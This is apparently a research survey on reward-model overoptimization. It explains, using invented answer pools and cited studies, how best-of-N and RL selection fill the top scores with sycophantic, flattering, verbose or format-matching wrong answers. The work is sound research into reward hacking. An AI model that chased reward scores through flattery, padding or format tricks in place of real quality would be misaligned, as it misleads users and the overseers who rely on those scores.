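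"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" gets its most direct evidence about the highest-scoring replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic. The researchers generated 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, that reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal selector that chose a truthful reply whenever there was one still ended up with a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful reply was available but a sycophantic one scored higher.

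That share would probably be lower for an ordinary chatbot, because the instruction made truthful replies scarce. Suppose only 96 of the 4,096 replies were truthful and scores within each group followed a bell curve. The best truthful reply would score about 2.5 standard deviations above the truthful average, and the best sycophantic reply about 3.6 above the sycophantic average. The truthful replies would have to score about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average to have an even chance of including the top-scoring reply.

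## How selection gathers inflated answers at the top

For sycophancy or any other spurious feature, the number of inflated answers in the upper tail of scores depends on how many answers have the feature, how many don't, and the gap between the two groups' average scores.

### A constructed pool of 10,000 answers

The figures in this example are invented. A policy generates 10,000 answers to one prompt. Of these, 200 are excellent, with a true quality of 2, and 9,800 are mediocre, with a true quality of 0. The reward model adds normally distributed random error, with a standard deviation of 1, to each score. A tenth of the mediocre answers also have a spurious feature, such as flattery, that adds 1.5 points to their scores.

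An excellent answer needs more than 1 point of lucky error to score above 3. A mediocre answer needs more than 1.5 points if it has the feature and more than 3 if it doesn't.

| Kind of answer | Number in pool | Chance of scoring above 3 | Number above 3 | Share of those above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 200 | 15.9% | 31.7 | 29% |
| Mediocre with the feature (inflated) | 980 | 6.68% | 65.5 | 60% |
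| Mediocre without it (lucky) | 8,820 | 0.135% | 11.9 | 11% |

About 109 answers, or roughly the top 1%, score above 3. About one in 50 of the answers counted as inflated would have scored above 3 through luck alone. If the feature added nothing, only about 45 answers would score above 3, of which 31.7 (71%) would be excellent and 13.2 lucky. Keeping the top 109 in that case would lower the cutoff to about 2.56, and 53% of them would be excellent.

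Excellent answers have the highest average score in this pool, but mediocre answers with the feature outnumber them nearly five to one. If 10% of the pool were excellent instead of 2%, excellent answers would make up 69% of those scoring above 3, instead of 29%.

Raising the cutoff can help or hurt, depending on how much the feature is worth.

| Value of the feature | Excellent share above 3 | Excellent share above 4 |
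|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 29% | 42% |
| 2.5 points | 9% | 6% |

The bell curve explains the reversal. If the feature adds a bonus of b points, the ratio of excellent to inflated answers at a score of s is proportional to exp((2 − b)s). When the bonus is smaller than the 2-point quality gap, this ratio grows with the score, so a stricter cutoff removes inflated answers faster than excellent ones. When the bonus is larger, the ratio shrinks as the score rises. If the two are equal, the ratio stays at 200 to 980.

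Even with a bonus of only 1.5 points, excellent answers don't outnumber inflated ones until the score reaches about 4.9, and only about 1 answer in 16,000 scores that high. With a bonus of 2.5 points, the answers above 4 can be mostly inflated and still be better than a random sample, since 6% of them are excellent, compared with 2% of the pool. The share of excellent answers doesn't fall below 2% until a score of about 6.9, which roughly 1 answer in 1.5 million reaches.

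### From score rank to best-of-N

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe the effect of best-of-N for any mixture of answers. They rank a policy's possible answers to a prompt by score and write u for the rank, so an answer at u = 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the others. Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at rank u. The average quality of the best-of-N answer is then

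V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

An answer at rank u wins if the other N − 1 answers all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N answers could win. Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy is the same identity with agreement in place of quality.

With N at 64, the winner comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. In the constructed pool, best-of-64 returns an excellent answer 23% of the time with the 1.5-point feature and 38% without it. A sample of 64 contains at least one excellent answer 73% of the time, so with the feature, the reward model usually scores a worse answer highest even when an excellent one is available.

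The value of one more sample has a similar formula:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra answer changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, and the expected change in quality is then the difference between their two ranks. Let Q(u) be the average quality of answers at score quantile u. Going from N to N + 1 samples changes expected quality by the integral of Q's slope weighted by u^N(1 − u). This weight is largest near u = 1 − 1/N, so going from 64 to 65 samples helps if Q is rising around the top 1.5% of scores and hurts if it is falling there.

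From this, Gui and colleagues prove that V cannot change direction more often than Q does. If true quality rises with score rank all the way to the top, more samples never hurt. If it rises and then falls, best-of-N results can do the same, and it is best to stop at the first extra sample that doesn't help.

A flaw that affects only the top-scoring answers also stays hidden until N is large. Suppose a reward model misjudges only the top 0.1% of answers, and true quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The flaw can then change average quality by at most 0.4 percentage points at N = 4, 6 points at N = 64 and 63 points at N = 1,000. A test with four samples would therefore reveal almost nothing about how the reward model will behave with a thousand.

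*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact example with five possible answers and two flawed reward models. One reward model overrates answers the policy rarely writes, and the other overrates the answer the policy writes most often.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score with rare flaw | Score with common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
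| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A random answer has an average quality of 0.31. With the rare flaw, best-of-8 raises this to 0.68, because the sample usually contains c but not d or e. With 64 samples the average falls to 0.35, and with thousands it approaches 0.10, the quality of e. With the common flaw, even best-of-2 lowers the average to 0.18, because a makes up half of all answers. The initial improvement depends on the flaw being rare, so a feature like flattery could lower quality at a very small N if the policy uses it often.

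### How the type of error changes the top

The random error in the constructed pool followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Other kinds of error can lead to very different results, even without a spurious feature. The next table shows the share of answers at a given score that are excellent. As before, 2% of all answers are excellent, but none have a spurious feature. The error has a standard deviation of 1, except in the last row, where it is 1 for excellent answers and 2 for mediocre ones.

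| Random error | At a score of 3 | At a score of 5 | At a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 53% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 34% | 12% | 5% |
| Gaussian, but larger for mediocre answers | 7% | 1% | under 0.1% |

A high score can come from high quality or from a large error. If the error is Gaussian, each extra point of upward error is less likely than the last. An excellent answer needs 2 points less upward error than a mediocre one to reach the same score, so it becomes many times more likely to reach that score as the score rises, and this ratio grows without limit.

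Under Laplace error, the probability of a lucky error falls by the same factor with each extra point. A 2-point head start therefore makes an excellent answer about 17 times more likely to reach any high score. This advantage doesn't grow as the score rises, so the share of excellent answers among high scorers levels off at 26%.

Heavy-tailed error produces extreme values more often than light-tailed error does. To score 10, a mediocre answer needs an error of 10 points and an excellent one needs an error of 8, but under this distribution an error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 8. As scores rise further, the share of excellent answers falls back towards 2%, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality.

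Gui and colleagues prove these three limits in general, assuming that quality has a maximum and that error doesn't depend on quality. As N grows, the quality of the best-of-N answer approaches the maximum with Gaussian error, levels off above the average with Laplace error, and eventually returns to the average with heavy-tailed error. That return can take an N far beyond any practical value. With Student's t error, the gain over the average shrinks roughly as N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At N = 512 that factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30, and their simulations showed no decline for ν = 30.

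The last row drops the assumption that error is independent of quality. If Gaussian error is largest at one level of quality, best-of-N approaches that level as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N becomes worse than a random choice. This happened in a simulation where the score ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on pairs doesn't prevent it.

Spurious features can create the same problem when weak answers have them more often than strong ones. In the constructed pool, only mediocre answers had the feature that added 2.5 points, and the share of excellent answers fell from 9% among those scoring above 3 to 6% among those scoring above 4. If a tenth of the excellent answers had the feature too, their share would instead rise from 13% to 21% between the same cutoffs. A feature that is equally common in good and bad answers makes selection less efficient, but strict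 enough selection still picks the strongest answers.

Some features are much less evenly spread. Only false answers can receive the bonus of about 2.5 points that Wang and colleagues found for invented details about events that never happened. That finding doesn't show how often such features matter in practice, and when Gui and colleagues tested real pools of answers, they found declines only in code generation.

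### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can judge. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this protection can fail completely if scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The average score can then be arbitrarily high even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily small.

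Suppose the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t². If we change the policy so that 1% of its answers come from those scoring above 1,000, the average score rises by about 20 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If we instead draw only 0.01% of answers from those scoring above 100,000, the average again rises by about 20 points, but the divergence is only about 0.001. For comparison, best-of-64 has a divergence of up to 3.2.

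Nearly all of this policy's answers are the same as before, so its average true quality hardly changes. If the scores were not heavy-tailed, and the chance of scoring above t were exp(−t), either change would raise the average score by only 10 points and have a divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but acknowledge that training may not find them. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if error and quality both have light tails, error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

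To find out which case applies, they measured the scores of two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian. So did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify, because one outlier could have indicated a heavy tail.

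They also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with about 0.33 for the Llama model's usual output, but it was extremely improbable under that model. A policy that used it for 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 but an average score only about 0.02 points higher. This is good evidence that Starling wasn't vulnerable to the simplest form of the problem, at least among strings this search could find. However, results from two small models from before mid-2024 are weak evidence about current ones.

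Light-tailed scores also don't rule out inflation, because error may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give a striking example. True quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores every answer more than 1 point from the average perfectly. For the rest, it adds Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has no heavy tail. Even so, answers of ordinary quality outnumber exceptional ones by about 150 to 1 at a score of 4, and the average quality of the highest-scoring answers approaches only 1, however high the scores go. (Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, the average of the whole pool, but a very high score still favors answers at the upper end of the range with errors.)

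The constructed pool gives similar results under a KL penalty. The ideal trained policy multiplies each group's share by exp(average score/β), apart from a factor common to all groups. With a 1.5-point feature, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the excellent share from 28% to 60%. With a 2.5-point feature, the same change lowers the excellent share from 7% to 3%. Weakening the penalty therefore helps or hurts for the same reason as raising the cutoff, and the scores alone don't show which case applies.

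### Whether accuracy at the top is enough

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward model's errors on high-reward answers matter far more than its other errors. Their theorem assumes that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the score is a function f of true quality. Scores must also be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so f can only rearrange the levels of quality. The KL divergence of the ideal trained policy is then the same for every f, and its expected quality is

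∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) exp(u/β) du / (β(exp(1/β) − 1))

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of an answer that scores u. The exponential gives most of the weight to high scores, so when β is 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top tenth of scores.

The formula lets us compare errors in different places. The next table shows the expected quality after training if the reward model reverses the order of some answers and ranks the rest correctly. The average quality before training is 0.50.

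| Answers in reversed order | Quality with β = 0.1 | Quality with β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Worst 90% | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Best 10% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Best 50% | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Reversing the reward model's ranking of the worst 10% of answers makes no visible difference. Reversing the worst 90% hurts quality at first, but quality improves as the penalty weakens, because the policy concentrates on the best 10%, which the reward model still ranks correctly. When the best half is reversed, quality instead falls as the penalty weakens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimization comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region, and that ranking the best answers correctly is enough for effective training.

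If a reward model's score depends only on true quality, two equally good answers must get the same score, so inflation as this report defines it cannot occur. Real reward models violate this premise whenever they give different scores to confident and hedged versions of the same correct answer, or to plain and bulleted versions of equally useful text.

The first conclusion holds even without the premise. If we replace f⁻¹(u) with Q(u), the average true quality of all answers at score rank u, the formula still holds when scores are spread evenly, and answers with high scores still dominate the result.

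The second conclusion doesn't hold. Under the premise, a correctly ranked excellent answer fills a place at the top that no mediocre answer can take. But suppose the reward model scores all 200 excellent answers in the constructed pool at exactly their true quality of 2. If the feature is worth 2.5 points, about 880 mediocre answers score above them. No excellent answer is then in the top 8% of the pool, so selection misses them even though their scores are correct.

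"High-reward region" can therefore mean answers that are truly good or answers that score highly, and inflation makes these groups differ. Distinguishing excellent answers from good ones, as the grading rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* are designed to do, helps with the first group. Removing inflated answers from the second requires examples of mediocre answers that score highly.

### What the scaling laws measured

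Researchers had seen quality decline under heavy optimization before anyone had a detailed theory. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold reward.

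The gold reward usually rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 with about 150 samples and fall to 0.75 with about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

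Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better results. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

They also derive how much of a high score is real when quality and error are independent and both Gaussian. The expected quality of an answer exceeds the average by its excess score times

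variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error have equal variance, half of the excess score reflects true quality. Under these assumptions, true quality always rises with the score, so the observed declines must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the error depended on quality, since the reward models they tested had light tails. Spurious features could create this dependence, but the experiment wasn't designed to identify the cause.

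Gao and colleagues' setup probably also misses much of the inflation that affects human users, because the decline it measures comes only from differences between the proxy and the gold model. If the gold model overrates long answers, the setup counts extra length as true quality, and a proxy that shares this preference appears correct.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Length was not the only source of error, because correcting for it changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop win rates from declining, and may have made the decline worse.

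Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far more preference data would help. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons. To test it, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the best gain from best-of-N closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well.

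By this formula, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula also suggests letting K grow with log M. For best-of-N, this means increasing N roughly in proportion to M, so a reward model trained on few comparisons can't support a very large N.

Aouad and colleagues' model assumes the labels depend only on true quality and random noise. More comparisons then average out the noise and remove answers that reached the top by chance, but they wouldn't remove inflated answers if the labels were biased toward length or flattery.

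A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers also doesn't reliably predict how well it trains a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges that compare two stories and write a verdict. Judges that reasoned before deciding agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed test set. But in seven of eight matched settings, judges that gave only a verdict trained better policies, according to the same gold model. In one comparison, the policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, slightly below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training.

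Like the judges that did better, the gold model gives only a verdict, so it may share their errors. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The drop from 803 to 501 still shows that a judge that looks accurate on ordinary stories can be unreliable on the stories that training produces.

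### Errors that do no harm

Not every wrong score makes training worse. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by studying which answers become more likely during reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, training raises an answer's log-probability, up to a term shared by all answers, at the rate

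probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's current average score)

An answer that scores below the current average therefore becomes less likely. Whether its score is slightly or far too low usually matters little, unless it is the best answer. Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect, because the first factor is tiny.

An error can help if it lowers the score of a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. If the scores are correct, the rate, which is an answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, is 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, for the best answer and 0.3 × 1.24, or about 0.37, for the mediocre one.

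Training thus favors the mediocre answer. Once the policy writes it almost every time, progress towards the best answer nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, training shifts directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily long training time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They saw a similar effect with a real language model that had to satisfy two formatting instructions at once. When one was much easier than the other, giving half credit for satisfying either could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while giving credit only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both.

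Inflation is mostly harmful because it raises the scores of mediocre answers, whereas a beneficial error would lower them. It can slow training even if the inflated answers never outscore the excellent ones, as long as they score above the policy's average and are more common than the excellent ones.

Rare reward-model errors can matter more in best-of-N sampling than in reinforcement learning. An inflated answer that appears once in 10,000 samples may have little effect on reinforcement learning, at least early in training. Best-of-N with N = 10,000 will include such an answer about 63% of the time, and will select it if it scores highest. Whether an error is harmless therefore also depends on the policy and on how developers use the scores.

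Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally. Shang and colleagues tried a version that ignores a wrong ranking if every worse answer scores below the policy's average. They trained each of four language models with 13 reward models and used another reward model as the standard of true quality. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

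## How much of the upper tail is inflated: the measurements

In the invented pools above, we knew each answer's true quality and how much of its score reflected that quality. With real answers, researchers can often check only whether an answer is correct, and the figures they report don't all measure the same thing.

### Wrong share, tail excess and inflated share

Three quantities describe the answers in the upper tail:

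- The wrong share is the percentage of them that are incorrect.
- The tail excess is their average true quality minus the average over all answers to the same prompts. If quality means correctness, this is accuracy at the top minus the policy's overall accuracy.
- The inflated share is the percentage that would leave the upper tail if we neutralized a spurious feature.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, a simple equation connects the wrong share and the tail excess:

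wrong share = 100% − overall accuracy − tail excess

Many of the top answers can therefore be wrong even when the tail excess is positive. If a policy is right 30% of the time and the tail excess is +20 points, half of the top answers are wrong. For a policy that is right 95% of the time with a tail excess of +4 points, 1% are wrong.

Neither figure determines the inflated share. The next table shows three invented prompts with 32 answers each. The upper tail is the top four answers, and the spurious feature is length.

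| Prompt | Correct among all 32 | Correct in top four | Answers that leave the top four when length is neutralized | Wrong share | Tail excess | Inflated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 2 | none | 50% | +44 points | 0% |
| Medium | 16 | 3 | 1 wrong, 1 correct | 25% | +25 points | 50% |
| Easy | 32 | 4 | 3 correct | 0% | 0 points | 75% |
| Average | | | | 25% | +23 points | 42% |

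On the hard prompt, the reward model ranks the answers perfectly, but the policy wrote only two correct ones, so the top four must include two wrong answers. On the easy prompt, length determines which correct answers rank highest. Three of the top four have inflated scores, but this does no harm if only correctness matters.

The share of wrong answers limits the harm inflation can do, because answers that are both wrong and inflated can't outnumber the wrong ones. In the example, 25% of the top answers are wrong on average, but only 8% are both wrong and inflated.

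A negative tail excess is better evidence of a systematic fault. Correct answers would score higher without scoring errors. So if small errors are more common than large ones, and errors are equally large for right and wrong answers, the highest-scoring answers can't be less accurate than the average. If they are less accurate, either something raises the scores of wrong answers or those scores vary more than the scores of right answers.

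### Tail excess in 13 reward models

Gui and colleagues measured the tail excess of 13 trained reward models on PPE, a public collection from 2024 that records whether each answer is correct. PPE covers competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), exam questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval). Each task has about 510 prompts, with 32 answers per prompt from four chatbots of the time. The upper tail is the top four of the 32 answers.

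In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in Python programming.

The comparison included a dummy scorer that simply prefers verbose answers. Its tail excess was negative on all five tasks, so the most verbose answers were less accurate than average. The trained reward models may still give unearned credit for length, but in most cases the other information they use outweighs it.

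The next table shows the six exceptions. Rank accuracy is how often a correct program outscores a wrong one. The last column compares best-of-32 with the best choice of N.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, points | Best N | Accuracy lost at N = 32, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
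| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

(The Skywork model here is an older one than the Skywork-Llama-8B in earlier sections.)

For the last four models, the best N is 1, so a program chosen at random is more likely to work than the one with the highest score. These models also score the wrong program higher in more than half of all pairs. Their top scores are unreliable because their ranking is poor across the whole score range. This weakens the case for treating the upper tail as a special problem, at least in this collection. Gui and colleagues found that rank accuracy was almost as good as the tail excess at predicting where a limit on N would help (0.972 against 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

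The answers that Starling-7B scores highest are worse than those of the other five models, even though its scores on ordinary text looked roughly Gaussian in tests by Kwa and colleagues. The shape of the score distribution is therefore weak evidence of whether the highest-scoring answers are good.

The results also depend on which chatbot wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +13.0 points with programs by Llama 3 8B, but −12.7 with programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The sign also changed between chatbots for the other five reward models. The inflated share probably varies just as much, so a single figure for a reward model would mean little unless the reader knew which chatbot's answers were scored.

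Gui and colleagues then compared the wrong programs in the top four with other wrong programs. The high-scoring ones looked more finished. They were about 13% longer and had three more lines. They were also 12.8 percentage points more likely to have an explanation outside the code, 2.9 points more likely to have a description inside the function, and slightly more likely to be valid Python, but 13.3 points less likely to contain examples or tests.

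These differences fit the biases towards length and polish that other researchers have found, but they don't show that length or polish caused the programs' top scores, because nobody rescored the programs after removing the explanations and extra lines. These features may also be common among correct programs, in which case favoring them would be partly justified.

A tail of four answers out of 32 is also wide, and a pool of 32 can't show what happens in the top 1%. With the top two answers as the tail, the same six combinations were negative, as was one more on GPQA. With the top eight, the result for Eurus-7B became slightly positive.

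### The top 1% in mathematics

To look more closely at the top scores, Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, to generate 256 answers to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Several reward models scored these answers, with or without the question. The top 1% is two or three answers per problem.

The only clear failure came from Tulu-3 8B when it received the answer without the question. Its tail excess was +5.4 points with the question and −3.1 points without it. Its accuracy without the question peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256.

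Two further tests count against the obvious explanation, that a reward model can't judge a solution without knowing the problem. One replaced the question with a note saying it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

| What the reward model received | Tail excess, top 1% | Boxed final answers, top 1% minus the rest | Length, top 1% compared with the rest |
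|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +5.4 points | +8.4 points | −2.0% |
| Note and answer | +4.9 points | +6.7 points | +0.6% |
| Wrong question and answer | +2.3 points | +2.4 points | +2.7% |
| Answer alone | −3.1 points | −2.6 points | −2.9% |

Replacing the question with a note hardly changed the tail excess, so the missing information can't explain the failure. In the answer-alone version, the solution also appeared as a message from the user instead of a reply from the chatbot. Gui and colleagues consider this change of role an important alternative explanation.

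Length doesn't explain the failure either, because the top answers were slightly shorter than the rest both when the tail excess was highest and when it was negative.

The difference in how often answers have a box is more suggestive, because it is close to the tail excess in all four versions. MATH-500 answers normally put the final result in a marked box, and the grading program looks for it there, so a correct solution without a box presumably counts as wrong. If three quarters of boxed answers are correct, an 8.4-point increase in boxed answers would raise measured accuracy by about 6 points, more than the entire 5.4-point excess. Four data points are weak evidence, but some of this reward model's apparent skill in the upper tail may be a preference for a format that the grading program requires.

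To calculate the share of top answers that were wrong from the tail excess, we also need the policy's overall accuracy, which Gui and colleagues show only as a line on a chart. We can still set an upper limit on it. With a different reward model, the tail excess on the same 256 answers per problem reached +10.1 points, and accuracy at the top can't exceed 100%, so overall accuracy was at most 89.9%. At least 4.7% of the Tulu model's top answers were therefore wrong when it received the question with the answer, and at least 13.2% when it received only the answer.

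The true shares may be much higher. If overall accuracy was 75%, for example, the share that was wrong was 19.6% with the question and 28.1% without it. This 8.5-point difference is the same whatever the overall accuracy.

### A steeper fall with larger samples

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found much larger declines. They used a smaller policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and mainly the DeBERTa reward model. For each question, they sampled up to 512 answers and checked whether the highest-scoring one was correct. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that goes well beyond mathematics.

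They also tested a correction, which they call caution. It rests on the idea that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it usually handles. The method has three steps:

1. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal state, using the policy's ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions.
2. When a new answer arrives, the squared error of this prediction measures how unusual the answer is. The error is small for familiar kinds of answers and large for strange ones.
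3. The method subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward score and selects the answer with the highest result.

In symbols, with λ for the strength of the penalty:

corrected score = reward score − λ × prediction error

The table shows accuracy with and without this correction. The last column shows the accuracy of choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error, regardless of its reward score.

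| Questions | Reward score, best N | Reward score, N = 512 | Corrected score, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With N at 512, the selected answer has a 99.4% chance of being in the top 1% of the policy's answers by reward-model score. The accuracy figures therefore imply that roughly 28.5% of answers at the extreme top are wrong on GSM8K, 91.5% on MATH-500 and 98.3% on BIG-Bench Hard.

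The tail excess is harder to determine because the published table doesn't include accuracy at N = 1. That accuracy can't be higher than the peak, so on GSM8K the answers selected from 512 were at most 7.8 points less accurate than average ones. They may well have been more accurate, since accuracy can fall from its peak and still be higher than it would be without selection.

The correction helps separate the reward model's mistakes from the policy's. On GSM8K, selecting answers by the corrected score gave a right answer on 81.1% of questions, so the policy had written a right answer to at least that many. Selecting by the uncorrected score gave a right answer on only 71.5%. On at least 9.6% of questions, then, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first although the policy had also written a right one. These questions make up at least a third of those on which the uncorrected score led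 to a wrong selection.

On MATH-500, the same calculation with the penalty alone gives only 3.4 points out of 91.5. Nearly all the top answers were wrong, but from these figures we can attribute only a small part of that to the reward model, because they don't show how often a right answer was available. On BIG-Bench Hard, it gives 20.4 points out of 98.3. All three results are lower limits, because a better selector might have found more right answers.

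On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most familiar-looking answer, worked better than combining it with the reward score. The correction also doesn't completely stop the decline. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as improving steadily with N, but in their table it falls from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1%.

### A wrong answer in first place

One of their examples is a word problem about laundry. Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. One long answer had four numbered steps but halved David's amount instead of Sarah's, giving 50 pounds.

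The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000 (the paper's text gives the 99.8th percentile). The correction moved it down to 996th. For a different problem, the correction raised a short correct solution from 976th to first.

The laundry example doesn't establish that length inflated the answer's score, although it looks like a textbook case. The answer was long, but it was also unusual because it lacked the final line that the instructions required. The correction penalizes everything unusual at once, so the missing line probably explains much of the answer's fall. To find out whether length put the answer first, someone would have to shorten it, keep the mistake and score it again.

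The missing line may also affect the accuracy figures. Yu and colleagues remark that on easier problems, most answers contain the right result but not all follow the required format. If the grading program rejects those that don't, the reward model may sometimes be choosing correct solutions that are marked wrong. The three high-scoring wrong answers they print all lack the required line, but all three also contain real mistakes.

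Format probably matters most on BIG-Bench Hard. Many of its tasks are multiple choice, so even random guesses should be right far more than 1.7% of the time. A reward model that gives high scores to long explanations without a clearly marked choice could produce such a low figure, even if some of them reach the right conclusion. So it's safer to treat 98.3% as the share of top answers that failed the test than as the share with bad reasoning.

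### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups tested GSM8K. Yu and colleagues saw accuracy drop by 7.8 points. Gui and colleagues gave four reward models the question and 256 answers, and found no drop larger than 0.7 points and none clearly larger than chance would produce.

One obvious difference between the two studies is their reward models. In the GSM8K test by Fein and colleagues, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance when right and wrong solutions had similar lengths. The four models in the other study ranked the right answer above the wrong one 71% to 80% of the time.

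But the reward model can't be the only reason, because Skywork's 1-billion-parameter model, built on Llama 3.2, appears in both studies. It showed no clear decline in Gui and colleagues' pool. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, its accuracy rose and then fell, and it did worse than the DeBERTa model, so something about the answers must also matter.

Gui and colleagues sampled answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy with settings that exclude the least likely words. Yu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter policy with a setting that allows more variety. The Yu pool probably contained more strange answers, and reward models are most likely to make large mistakes on those.

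The number of answers sampled also matters, because a flaw that affects only the highest-scoring answers is hard to detect in small pools. Most of the evidence that the upper tail isn't inflated comes from pools of 32. Best-of-32 selects an answer from the top 0.2% by score only 6% of the time, compared with 40% for best-of-256 and 64% for best-of-512.

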